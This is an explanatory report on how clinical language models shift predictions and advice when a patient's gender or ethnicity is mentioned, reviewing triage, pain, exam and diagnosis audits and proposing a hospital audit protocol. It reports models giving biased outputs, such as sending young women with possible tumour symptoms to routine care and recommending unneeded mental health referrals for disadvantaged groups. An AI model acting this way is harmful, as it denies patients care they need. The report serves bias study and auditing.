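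An earlier draft of the six cases included the patient's own pain score. Two of the four models copied it every time, and the other two copied it in 61% and 83% of responses. If Young and Matthews had left the score in, they would have found almost no differences, simply because the models were copying the score instead of assessing pain.

Recommendations varied far more between models than between patients. For the same White man, the share of responses with the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models. Gemma 3 recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often when an outside company hosted it at higher numerical precision than when a compressed copy ran locally. The serving software also differed, so precision may not be the cause, but auditing one copy is not enough to establish how the other behaves.

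Other fairness checks can't replace the swap either. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage by the same two researchers, found that gender consistently shifted a DeepSeek model's answers in one direction, although the model's calibration was nearly equal for men and women.

### Clear cases and ambiguous ones

When a case is clear, a demographic mention can do little to change a model's diagnosis. In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 576 descriptions of obvious anorexia and 576 ambiguous ones, and asked ten model configurations for the most likely diagnosis. For the obvious cases, the answer was almost always anorexia, whoever the patient was.

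For ambiguous cases with the same symptoms, the models diagnosed depression in 25% of White patients, 62% of Black patients and 71% of Latino patients. They diagnosed anorexia in 46% of Asian patients and 25% of White patients. Noise can't explain gaps this large, because 97.5% of the diagnoses stayed the same when the researchers repeated a sample of cases at a slightly different temperature. Half of that sample were obvious cases, but even if all the changes were in the ambiguous half, only about 5% of the ambiguous diagnoses would have changed.

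All of these descriptions concern one kind of illness, and the models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are no longer current. The contrast still affects how to read Young and Matthews, because the same models that looked perfectly fair on obvious cases reacted strongly on ambiguous ones. A hospital that tests only textbook cases could miss this reaction.

The number of cases matters more than the number of responses. An auditor who runs six cases a thousand times each learns a lot about those six but little about other patients. With the case as the unit of analysis, the strongest possible result is that all six differences are in the same direction, which happens by chance 2 times in 64, or 3.1%. Correcting for seven comparisons requires a result below about 0.7%, so the six new cases in Young and Matthews's audit could not have produced a significant finding.

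### Labels, names and rankings

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared stated labels, names, dialect and earlier conversations as cues to a user's race. They sent 14.8 million requests for health, salary or legal advice to three models. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two cues led to clearly opposite conclusions about which race the model favoured. An auditor who relied on one cue would have contradicted the result from most cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% of the time for gender.

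Models often miss the weaker cues to a user's identity. GPT-5.2 identified a Black user in 99% of cases when the prompt stated it, but in only 9% to 36% when the prompt gave a name, depending on the list of names. If names have no effect on a model's answers, the model may not have connected them with a group. Dialect can change the answers even when the model doesn't identify the group, because it changes the wording of the whole request. OLMo 2 never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than those of the other models. Pooling the cues would hide these differences, so Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting each one separately.

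Using a single name to represent a group can also give misleading results. In Young and Matthews's first round, Gemma 3 rated pain slightly higher for every other group than for White men, but nearly all of the difference came from Greg Baker, one of the two White male names. When the other groups were compared with Todd Walsh, the second White male name, the average difference was 0.01 points. The researchers did not test this formally, but if they had used only Greg Baker, they might have reported a bias against White men.

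The form of the question may also affect measured sensitivity. An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, signalled race and gender only through names, and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so they did not find the reversal. For triage, however, the rankings were too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as the one in the aid study.

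Ranking candidates introduces its own distortions. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 places, which is at least comparable to any demographic effect in the study. When four candidates had identical files and different names, the models ranked them as equal every time. They did the same when only a hobby differed, so these ties are not evidence about race specifically. The models also described such comparisons, unprompted, as tests of fairness or bias 89% of the time, compared with 2% when the researchers disguised the test by varying the candidates' qualifications.

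Vohra and Ravikiran checked their method by adding artificial differences to the triage rankings. Their analysis estimated an added difference of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. Without a check like this, an auditor who finds no difference can't know whether the method could have detected one.

### A protocol for a hospital

A hospital could run the following audit before using a model and after every update. The computing is cheap. Young and Matthews paid $14.68 for about 37,000 responses from commercial services. Real notes are longer and would cost more to process, but most of the expense would be doctors' time.

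1. Fix the model version, prompt, temperature and decision threshold exactly as doctors will use them.
2. Choose about 300 of the hospital's own cases, including many on which doctors might reasonably disagree. Have doctors write down beforehand how the mention should change the output in each, if at all.
3. Prepare one set of versions that states gender and ethnicity, and another that signals them through several names per group. Add a version with an irrelevant detail, such as eye colour, to see how much any extra words change the output.
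4. Run every version of each case five to ten times, in random order. A classifier needs only one run.
5. For each decision and each cue, report the mean shift with its sign, the flip rate and the noise floor of both versions. Use McNemar's test or a similar paired test for the direction, count cases rather than runs, and correct for the number of comparisons.
6. Where doctors expected no change, call the model stable only if the whole confidence interval lies within a margin they chose in advance. If the interval is wider than that, the result is inconclusive.
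7. Change some of one group's answers on purpose, by an amount that doctors would consider harmful, and repeat the analysis. If it misses the planted difference, add cases and start again.

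## Do stronger models today react more?

Most recent tests use chat models rather than BERT-type classifiers, and their results conflict on whether stronger models react more. The most accurate models tend to change their answers least on exam questions, but accuracy poorly predicts how strongly a model reacts to gender or ethnicity in hospital records.

### Intensive-care notes again

*DeVisE* is the closest successor to van Aken and colleagues' comparison. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues tested eight chat-type models on 1,001 notes from a newer version of the same Boston database, and again cut the discharge summaries down to what doctors knew at admission. Without training on either task, the models predicted whether each patient would die in hospital and which of four ranges the length of their intensive-care stay would fall into.

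The researchers changed one detail at a time, which gave 166,731 altered notes. Most changes were to vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure, and 20,020 were to age. Only 4,004 were to ethnicity and 1,001 to gender.

In the by-model results for gender and ethnicity, which cover length of stay, predictions from GPT-OSS-120B and Phi4 shifted most, and those from DeepSeek-R1-Distill and Qwen-2.5 shifted least. The average shifts were small, but the flip rate reached 23% in the worst case because many patients were close to the border between two ranges. Where the differences were significant, most models predicted shorter stays for women and for Asian and White patients, and longer stays for Black patients. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues link this pattern to known disparities in health care. Whether it would harm patients depends on how a hospital uses the prediction, since a longer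 expected stay could lead to more preparation or to worse treatment.

These are the four models that shifted most or least, with their accuracy on the full notes:

| Model | Correct about death | Correct about length of stay | Shift for gender and ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88% | 28% | Large |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 67% | 30% | Small |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 60% | 28% | Small |
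| Phi4-14B | 28% | 26% | Large |

The two most reactive models were the best and the worst of the eight at predicting death, so accuracy on that task does not explain how much a model reacts. Accuracy at predicting length of stay can't explain it either, because no model was right more than 31% of the time, and guessing would be right 25% of the time.

Even the figures for death are easy to misread, because only 7% of the patients died. Phi4 scored low because it predicted death far too often. Its published accuracy and recall imply that it did so for more than three-quarters of the patients. GPT-OSS had the opposite problem when the researchers replaced the notes with short lists of vital signs, age, gender and ethnicity. It was right 93% of the time, but its other scores match those of a program that predicts everyone survives. Changing a vital sign altered its prediction in only 1.6% of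 cases, so it looks robust as well as accurate, but its predictions are no use to a doctor.

DeepSeek's stability is less impressive for a similar reason. On the full notes, changing a vital sign moved its predicted length of stay to another range in only 0.8% of cases, the lowest rate of the eight models, compared with 6.1% for GPT-OSS. A low flip rate for gender is reassuring only if the model still responds to clinically important changes, and DeepSeek may hardly react even to a dangerous heart rate.

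### Exam questions

*Beyond Accuracy: Counterfactual Fragility and Demographic Bias in Clinical Evaluation of LLMs* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) reports the reverse of the 2021 pattern. The researchers gave six models 150 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a collection based on the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered every question as written, then again with each of six openings that described the patient as male or female and as White, Black or Hispanic. The researchers also had GPT-4o mini compare the explanations and flag any that seemed to rely on a stereotype.

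| Model | Accuracy | Answers changed | Stereotype flags per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 87.1% | 16.0% | 3.68 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 82.9% | 31.3% | 3.98 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 81.6% | 30.0% | 1.81 |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.4% | 30.7% | 3.55 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 71.9% | 48.7% | 5.09 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 55.0% | 59.3% | 2.75 |

The more accurate models tended to change their answers less often (rank correlation −0.83). With only six models, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Medical training doesn't explain the order of the models, because MedGemma and OpenBioLLM are both medical models.

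The test is seriously flawed because it put the new opening, often with a fixed age of 45, in front of the original one instead of replacing it. One question therefore introduced its patient as a 45-year-old White man and then, in the same sentence, as a 25-year-old woman. MedGemma changed its answer to that question for four of the six openings. The test also added the openings to a question about the statistics of a published study, which had no patient. Some answers must have changed because the text was garbled, and a weaker model is probably easier to confuse.

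Some of the changes in answers may also be due to chance. The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, so their answers can vary even when the prompt stays the same, and Purkayastha and colleagues do not report how often this happens. Answers vary more when a model is uncertain. OpenBioLLM was wrong almost half the time, so it might have come last even if the openings had no effect on its answers.

The published rates are also inconsistent. Purkayastha and colleagues count 1,097 changed answers in 5,400 comparisons, or 20.3%, but the six rates in the table average 36%. Each rate matches a whole number of questions out of 150 (24 of 150 is 16.0%), so the table may count the questions on which at least one opening changed the answer. But that conflicts with their statement that one opening changed more than 80% of OpenBioLLM's answers. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, though the gap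 between the best and the worst model is large.

The stereotype flags do not follow the same order. MedGemma's explanations received more flags than OpenBioLLM's, although MedGemma's answers were far more stable. The flags are weak evidence because no doctor checked them and GPT-4o mini put 62% of them in a catch-all category. Still, they suggest that a model with more stable answers may not give explanations with fewer stereotypes.

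Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025) also used licensing exam questions in *AMQA*, a test since renamed FairMedQA. They kept 801 questions whose right answer does not depend on who the patient is, and made six versions of each: White and Black, male and female, high and low income. One language model wrote a background meant to provoke bias, and another worked it into the question. GPT-4o-mini then answered the modified question. If its answer did not change, the first model rewrote the background, up to two more times.

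GPT-4.1 was the most accurate of the five models compared, with 89.9% on the original questions, and it had the smallest gaps. It scored 14.9 percentage points higher for White patients than for Black patients, and 10.9 points higher for men than for women. Qwen-Max had the largest gaps, at 29.1 and 28.1 points, even though it was more accurate than DeepSeek-V3 on every version of the questions. Among the models below GPT-4.1, then, higher accuracy did not always come with smaller gaps.

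Most of these gaps come from details other than the patient's gender or ethnicity. An earlier test that changed only gender or ethnicity found gaps of 0.5 to 4.2 points for GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, while the same two models had gaps of 14.1 to 20.1 points on Xiao and colleagues' questions. One of these questions asks how a chemotherapy drug works. In one version, a White man from an affluent suburb gets the drug at a nationally recognised cancer centre and feels well informed. In the other, a Black man from a poor area gets it at a community clinic and is confused about his treatment.

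Xiao and colleagues also removed every mention of gender, ethnicity and income from the original questions, and found no significant change in any model's answers. Bare mentions therefore seem to have little effect in exam questions, and the larger gaps come from invented life stories. Those gaps reflect something broader than sensitivity to a mention, but they are still a concern for hospitals because real notes contain such stories, often under "social history".

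### Why exams favour accurate models

Part of the link between accuracy and stability in these tests is arithmetic. When every version of a question has the same right answer, a model that always finds it can never change its answer. If a model's accuracy is *a* on both versions, and *a* is at least 50%, then

highest possible flip rate = 2(1 − a)

because the answers can differ only when at least one of them is wrong. With an accuracy of 87%, at most 26% of the answers can change. With 55%, up to 90% can. A stronger model will therefore tend to look more robust in an exam, whatever it has learned about gender and ethnicity.

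Risk predictions have no such limit, because a classifier can rank patients very well and still add four points to every woman's risk. The limit often doesn't apply to written advice either, because there may be no single right answer. Two models could both give acceptable advice even if one recommends a scan only to men.

Exams are also becoming too easy to show how much the strongest models react. Vals AI stopped adding new models to its *MedQA* leaderboard in April 2026 because almost all recent ones scored above 95%. If a model scores that high on two versions of an exam, no more than a tenth of its answers can differ between them, so measuring any further reactions would take another kind of test.

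A very high score can make a model look more biased. Vals AI inserted racial stereotypes into 2,000 exam questions, such as a statement that the patient seemed hostile. OpenAI's o1, which has the leaderboard's highest score (96.5%), did significantly worse on the altered questions for every ethnic group. So did Llama 3.1 70B, which scores 84.8%.

But the statistical test Vals AI used detects a given drop more easily in an accurate model, because scores near 100% vary less by chance. On 2,000 questions, a fall from 96.5% to 95% would be significant, while a fall from 80% to 78.5% would not. The result for o1 is evidence that stereotypes affected its answers, but not that they affected o1 more than they affected weaker models.

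### Emergency triage

Triage is closer to what a hospital might use a model for. A nurse rates each arriving patient's urgency from 1 (needs life-saving treatment at once) to 5 (can wait). *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models assign these levels and whether the patient's sex and ethnicity affect the result.

For the second question, they used real emergency records from the Boston hospital. They wrote 12 versions of each of the 190 records, one for every combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups, making 2,280 in total. Seven models assigned an urgency level to every version at a temperature of zero. The table shows the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest average urgency, and each model's score on Vals AI's exam leaderboard as a rough measure of its medical knowledge.

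| Model | Exam accuracy | Largest gap between groups, in levels | Significant effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 94.8% | 0.07 | None |
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 0.30 | Ethnicity |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84.8% | 0.06 | Ethnicity, and sex combined with ethnicity |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81.5% | 0.08 | None |
| GPT-4o mini | 72.4% | 0.66 | Sex, ethnicity and the two combined |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Not listed | 0.63 | Sex, ethnicity and the two combined |
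| Claude 3 Sonnet | Not listed | 0.57 | Sex, ethnicity and the two combined |

The model with the best exam score had one of the smallest gaps, and the model with the worst score had the largest. Among the models in between, a higher score did not always mean a smaller gap. GPT-4o scored higher than Llama 3.1 or Gemini 2.0 Flash, but its gap was several times as large.

Exam scores are a poor measure of triage skill, though, and Lee and colleagues tested GPT-4o and o3-mini on triage directly. On 1,000 Boston patients, GPT-4o chose the same urgency level as the nurse 56.8% of the time and o3-mini 49.1%. The weaker model, o3-mini, showed no significant reaction to sex or ethnicity, but it rated 43.4% of patients as less urgent than the nurse had.

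The result reversed on 580 patients from a Korean hospital, where o3-mini was right 60.4% of the time and GPT-4o 52.0%. A panel of experts later reviewed the Korean triage levels, while the Boston levels were the nurses' first judgements and include their mistakes. The Korean figures are therefore the better measure of correct triage, though the hospitals also use different triage systems. Either dataset alone would lead to the wrong general conclusion about how accuracy relates to bias.

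Surprisingly, GPT-4o mini treated White men as the least urgent, giving them an average level of 3.05, compared with 2.58 for Black men and 2.38 for Native Hawaiian women. White men had the least urgent average in only three of the seven models, including one tie, although Lee and colleagues write that this happened in all of them. GPT-4o rated American Indian patients least urgent, and Gemini 2.0 Flash rated Black men least urgent, although Gemini's differences were not significant.

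Lee and colleagues suspect that safety training has made some models overcorrect. Young and Matthews found almost no reaction in an audit of pain treatment, and suggested a similar explanation for the few differences that did appear. Neither team tested its explanation.

The largest gaps may come from only a few patients. Claude 3 Sonnet's averages are all multiples of 1/42, and those of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini are multiples of 1/44, 1/60 and 1/65 respectively. This suggests that these four models' averages each cover between 42 and 65 patients, while the other three models' averages fit the full 190. Lee and colleagues do not explain the difference. The gaps may be representative if the smaller groups are the patients for whom a model gave 12 usable answers, but they are about three to four times too large if the groups are the patients whose level changed between versions.

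Lee and colleagues also asked four of the models to reason step by step before answering. The largest gap between groups fell for all of them:

| Model | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Claude 3 Sonnet no longer had any significant effects. For GPT-4o, the effect of ethnicity remained, and the combined effect of sex and ethnicity became significant. The step-by-step averages seem to come from more patients, between 118 and 171, so some of the improvement may only reflect a different set of cases.

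Telling GPT-4o to think carefully left its accuracy, measured by agreement with the Boston nurses, almost unchanged at 56.6%. A longer prompt with detailed guidelines lowered it to 51.0%. If the smaller gaps are real, models can become less sensitive to gender and ethnicity without becoming better at the task.

### Reactions shared by many models

Several well-known studies show how often clinical language models react to mentions of a patient's gender or ethnicity. Because these studies pool the results of many models or test only one, they can't show whether stronger models react more.

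*Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases* (Zack, Lehman and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first large tests of a chat model. When asked to invent typical patients for teaching, GPT-4 described too many men with diseases that are about equally common in both sexes, such as COVID-19, and too few Hispanic and Asian patients.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, repeated much of that work with three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan. They gave each model 19 cases in 32 versions and ran every version 25 times. Changing the patient's sex significantly altered the rank of the diagnosis that experts preferred in eight cases, and changing the ethnicity from Han to a minority did so in seven. No group did consistently worse across the cases. With 1,200 answers for each sex in each case, even a trivial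 shift in rank can be statistically significant, so these counts are a better measure of how widespread the reactions were than of how much they mattered.

Omar, Soffer and colleagues published a far larger test in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They ran nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations (Mount Sinai, *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, 2025). The models sometimes changed the urgency, tests or treatment when only the background changed. Some recommended mental health evaluations because of who the patient was rather than for a medical reason. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients described as rich, and no further tests more often for those described as poor.

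Three of the same researchers worked on a follow-up about digestive complaints. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 100 cases, each in a neutral version and 33 versions that stated the patient's background. The clearest differences were again in mental health referrals. The odds of a referral were 1.50 times as high for a Black transgender woman as for the neutral patient, and 1.49 times as high for a patient on a low income. If 20% of neutral patients were referred, an odds ratio of 1.5 would mean about 27%.

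PubMedBERT lowered the probability of most common diagnoses when a note described the patient as transgender. The chat models made a different mistake by treating the word as a reason to look for a mental health problem in someone with a stomach complaint. Levartovsky and colleagues did not compare the ten models with each other, so it is unclear whether the stronger ones did this more or less than average.

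### The newest models

None of the studies in this section tested GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6, which were all on Vals AI's leaderboard by April 2026, or any model released since. Most of their results come from models released in 2024 and 2025. Even the study that Purkayastha and colleagues published in September 2026 included GPT-4o mini, and the Claude 3 models in Lee and colleagues' triage test were already old when the results appeared.

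The better results for o3-mini and for step-by-step prompts give some reason to hope that the strongest current models may react less, since they reason before they answer. But o3-mini is a single model, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well without that kind of reasoning. Vals AI's result for o1 shows that a stereotype in a question can still sway a reasoning model.

### Is there a general relation?

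The table below compares pairs of models from each study that reported both accuracy and some measure of the models' reaction to gender or ethnicity mentions. The measures differ between studies, so the numbers can be compared only within a row.

| Test | More accurate model | Less accurate model | Did the more accurate one react more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| van Aken and colleagues, diagnoses | PubMedBERT: AUROC 83.8%, strong reaction | CORe: 83.5%, weaker reaction | Yes, judging by the charts |
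| van Aken and colleagues, death | PubMedBERT: AUROC 84.3%, 0.4-point drop for "White" | CORe: 84.0%, 0.8-point drop | No |
| Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues, intensive care | GPT-OSS: 88% on death, large shift | Qwen-2.5: 67%, small shift | Yes |
| Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues, intensive care | Qwen-2.5: 67% on death, small shift | Phi4: 28%, large shift | No |
| Purkayastha and colleagues, exam | MedGemma: 87.1%, 16.0% of answers changed | OpenBioLLM: 55.0%, 59.3% changed | No |
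| Xiao and colleagues, exam | GPT-4.1: 14.9-point gap by ethnicity | Qwen-Max: 29.1-point gap | No |
| Xiao and colleagues, exam | Qwen-Max: larger gaps | DeepSeek-V3: smaller gaps | Yes |
| Lee and colleagues, Boston triage | GPT-4o: 56.8%, gap of 0.30 levels | o3-mini: 49.1%, gap of 0.07 | Yes |
| Lee and colleagues, Korean triage | o3-mini: 60.4%, gap of 0.07 levels | GPT-4o: 52.0%, gap of 0.30 | No |

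More accurate models are not consistently more or less sensitive here to mentions of gender or ethnicity. Whether the more accurate model reacts more depends on the task, the two models compared and even which hospital's records define a correct answer. The most consistent pattern is in the two exam tests, where the best models react least, but the design of both tests favours accurate models, and neither isolates the effect of the mention.

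These results don't rule out that a model trained on one hospital's biased records scores better by reproducing the bias. Most of the chat models tested had no such training. Lee and colleagues did fine-tune two small models on past triage decisions, and one of them agreed with the Boston nurses more often than plain GPT-4o did, at 63.7%. They did not test whether fine-tuning also made it more sensitive to the patient's sex or ethnicity, which would be the most informative comparison for models that a hospital adapts to its own records.

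## How can this sensitivity harm patients?

A changed prediction harms a patient only if the new score falls on the other side of a threshold, staff follow the model, and the patient loses a test, a bed or a doctor's visit that she needed. Researchers have measured how often outputs change and how readily clinicians accept advice, but hardly anyone has followed patients to see whether a changed output led to a worse outcome.

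### From a shifted score to a missed visit

Adding "African American" to the notes lowered the average predicted risk of death by about 0.4 percentage points in all three models that van Aken and colleagues compared. Suppose a hospital sends a senior doctor to every patient whose predicted risk of deteriorating is above 20%, and 300 of 10,000 patients from one group have a predicted risk between 20% and 21%. If their predicted risks are spread evenly across that range, lowering each by 0.4 points would move 120 of them (0.4 × 300) below the threshold, and they would not get the visit.

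If the original predictions were right, about 24 of the 120 patients will deteriorate. If a visit prevents one in eight deteriorations, three of those 24 will deteriorate because they weren't visited.

However, the hospital also avoids 96 visits to patients who didn't need one. If it chose the 20% threshold because a visit just becomes worthwhile at that risk, it values one correct flag as much as avoiding four false alarms. Avoiding 96 false alarms is then worth 24 correct flags, which offsets all but about 0.3 of the correct flags lost.

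Larger shifts are far worse. Suppose the predicted risk drops by four points and patients are equally common at every level of risk up to 24%. Then 1,200 patients lose the flag, and 264 of them will deteriorate. The 936 avoided false alarms are worth 234 correct flags, which leaves a net loss of 30 correct flags. A shift ten times as large does a hundred times the damage. An average shift of 0.4 points is therefore nearly harmless if every patient's predicted risk falls by that much, but it could be serious if it comes from large drops for a few patients. Van Aken and colleagues published only averages, so we can't tell which happened.

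The hospital may also have chosen 20% because it has too few doctors to visit everyone who would benefit. In that case the 120 patients lose a visit clearly worth having, and their places go to patients from other groups whose risk is slightly lower. The hospital's overall results hardly change, so the harm to one group is easy to miss.

A missed test can affect later patients too, because the missing diagnosis biases the records used to train the next model. A mistaken judgement can also persist in the wording of a patient's notes. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* describes how clinicians copy terms such as "drug addict" or "non-compliant" from old notes into new ones, so every later care team sees one person's judgement.

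A language model that writes notes could add its own errors. The systematic review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* cites a test in which GPT-3.5 made up parts of patients' histories when writing medical reports and gave diagnoses that differed by race. Nobody seems to have traced such an error from one clinical language model through the records into another, so this spread remains a plausible risk.

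### Do clinicians follow biased advice?

Doctors could prevent the harm by ignoring the model whenever it was wrong. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested whether clinicians do this. They had 438 clinicians in the US and Canada read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. For each call, the clinicians chose whether to send medical help or, if they thought the man might turn violent, the police. The researchers randomly varied whether the man was Caucasian or African American and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim.

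Some of the clinicians also saw advice from a biased model. The researchers made it by fine-tuning GPT-2 on 2,000 short example sentences, after which it recommended calling the police much more often for African American and Muslim men.

Clinicians who got no advice treated the groups alike. Among those given direct recommendations by the biased model, the odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for an African American man as for a Caucasian man, and 1.49 times as high if the man was Muslim. Clinical training gave little protection, since the 516 people without it who took the same test reacted in much the same way.

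Other clinicians saw the biased model's output only as a flag for risk of violence, with no instruction, and their decisions showed no significant bias. Their odds ratio for African American men was 1.12, but its 95% interval (0.76 to 1.65) includes the 1.54 for direct recommendations, so that comparison alone can't prove that the phrasing matters. How closely the clinicians followed the model is better evidence. Their odds of calling the police were 2.82 times as high when the biased model recommended it as when it didn't, while a flag from the same model had no significant effect.

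The experiment shows that clinicians can pass on a model's bias. But the researchers deliberately created a strong bias, and a decision about the police is only loosely medical. A shift of a few points in a risk score might influence clinicians much less.

In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), fifty US physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a white man or a Black woman using the same script. They answered four questions about the case, got help from GPT-4, and could then change their answers. Their average score rose from 47% to 65% for the white man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman.

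Before receiving help, only 12% of the physicians chose the right first step, which was aspirin and a referral to the emergency department, and 26% would have sent the patient home with an appointment in a week.

Goh and colleagues checked that GPT-4's advice on this case didn't change with the patient's stated race or gender. The trial is therefore good evidence that doctors accept a chatbot's advice, but it can't show what they would do with biased advice. Worryingly, when the researchers put the same case to GPT-4 again in May 2024, it sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days instead of the emergency department. Most of the physicians had already leaned towards that wrong answer, so they would have had little reason to question it.

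### Why the same error costs some patients more

A model's error does more harm when it is in the same direction as the errors people already make. The review *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* cites a study of 808 American women whose heart or artery disease made them eligible for statins, which lower cholesterol. Black women had 0.53 times the odds of reporting that they took one (95% interval 0.36 to 0.78). If 60% of the comparison group reported taking a statin, about 44% of Black women would have done so.

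Emergency care has a similar gap. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a study of more than five million emergency visits, in which Black men were 41% more likely than white women to be assigned too low an urgency level. That comparison mixes the effects of race and sex. *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race* (Deb and Rodman, 2024) summarises earlier research as showing that physicians undertreat Black patients for every type of pain and in every setting.

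Suppose a nurse and a model each miss 10% of the seriously ill patients in one group and 20% in another. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss 1% of these patients in the first group and 4% in the second, so doubling each miss rate quadruples the share that nobody catches. If the model learned from nurses' past decisions, it will tend to miss the same patients as the nurse, and the 4% could rise towards 20%. CORe's lower diagnosis probabilities for African American patients are therefore more troubling than an equal drop for a group that already gets plenty of tests.

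Patients who ask a chatbot because they have no regular doctor may also act on its answer alone, without a later appointment where a doctor might correct a mistake. KFF's poll found that many people who ask a chatbot about their physical health do not follow up with a professional.

Groups with few patients in the training data are also at a disadvantage. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) provided some of the earliest evidence on how well a language model trained on clinical notes serves different groups, in *Hurtful Words*. They pre-trained a BERT-type model on the Boston intensive-care notes and used it for 57 prediction tasks. One task was to predict death in hospital. The other 56 were to predict 28 diagnoses or groups of diagnoses, each once from all of a patient's notes and once from the first note alone. About 81% of the patients were white.

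The researchers considered recall the most important measure, because a missed illness is usually worse than a false alarm. The table shows how many of the 57 tasks had a statistically significant gap in recall, and in how many of those the named group had higher recall.

| Group | Compared with | Tasks with a significant gap | Group had higher recall in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | 13 | 8 |
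| White patients | Other ethnic groups | 4 | 3 |
| Asian patients | Other ethnic groups | 8 | 5 |
| Black patients | Other ethnic groups | 5 | 1 |
| Hispanic patients | Other ethnic groups | 7 | 0 |
| Patients on Medicaid | Other types of insurance | 20 | 4 |

Some of these gaps are probably due to chance. In 57 tests at the 5% level, about three would be significant even if the model treated everyone equally well. For ethnicity and insurance, Zhang and colleagues also compared each group with whichever other group differed from it most, which makes a significant result more likely. The five gaps for Black patients are therefore weak evidence by themselves, but many of the ethnicity and insurance gaps remained after correction for the number of tests. The model also had higher recall for one disadvantaged group, patients who didn't speak English, in five of the seven tasks with a significant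 language gap.

The pattern is clearest for Hispanic patients. The model flagged them less often in all 18 tasks where the rate of flagging differed significantly, and it gave them fewer false alarms in all 20 tasks where the false alarm rate differed significantly. It predicted less illness for them overall, so it also missed more real illness. Part of the reason may be that their records contained fewer diagnoses. Zhang and colleagues used billing codes as the correct answers and couldn't check them for bias.

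These gaps are evidence of unequal accuracy, but *Hurtful Words* also contains a small example of sensitivity to a mention of ethnicity. The researchers gave SciBERT, a BERT-type model trained on scientific papers, a sentence about a patient who became violent, with the place he was sent left blank. The model filled in "hospital" for a white patient and "prison" for a Black one. They picked this example as an illustration, so it can't show how common such completions are.

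### Unneeded care and wrong explanations

A model can also harm patients by overestimating how sick they are. If it overestimates a small child's risk of a urinary infection, the child gets an unnecessary catheter. If it overestimates one group's urgency in a crowded emergency department, other patients wait longer. The extra care doesn't always go to disadvantaged patients, since the models that Omar and colleagues tested recommended more scans for rich patients.

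In tests by Omar, Levartovsky and their colleagues, models recommended unneeded mental health referrals mostly for patients from disadvantaged groups. Such a referral takes the patient's time, may cost money, and can delay the search for a physical cause. It may also leave a psychiatric entry in the patient's record, which other staff and models will read.

A model may also explain serious symptoms by a diagnosis that is typical of the patient's group and then stop looking. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three recent models one set of symptoms: persistent headache, blurred vision, other visual disturbances and morning nausea. These can mean that the pressure inside the skull is too high, and a brain tumour is one possible cause. Wong changed only the patient's gender and age and ran each version 30 times per model. This is how often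 the models sent young patients to the emergency room:

| Model | Young man | Young woman |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23.3% | 0% |

The models tended to diagnose the young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a rise in pressure inside the skull that is not caused by a tumour and mainly affects women of childbearing age. They recommended an ordinary doctor's appointment for these women, but still listed a tumour as a possible cause for the men. Yet they rated the symptoms about equally severe for both, at 7 to 9 out of 10. The difference between men and women disappeared at age 65.

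Gender is medically relevant to the diagnosis here, so it should affect the models' diagnoses, but it should not have determined their assessment of urgency as well. Suppose a tumour is the cause for 10% of young men with these symptoms and only 5% of young women, because the women more often have the other condition. A 5% chance of a brain tumour is still a reason for an urgent scan. The other condition, which the models favoured, can also permanently damage a patient's sight.

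The gaps are far too large to be noise. However, all 630 runs used the same symptoms, so Wong's result shows that three different models make this mistake, but not how often they make it with other symptoms.

### Labels that move sick patients down the queue

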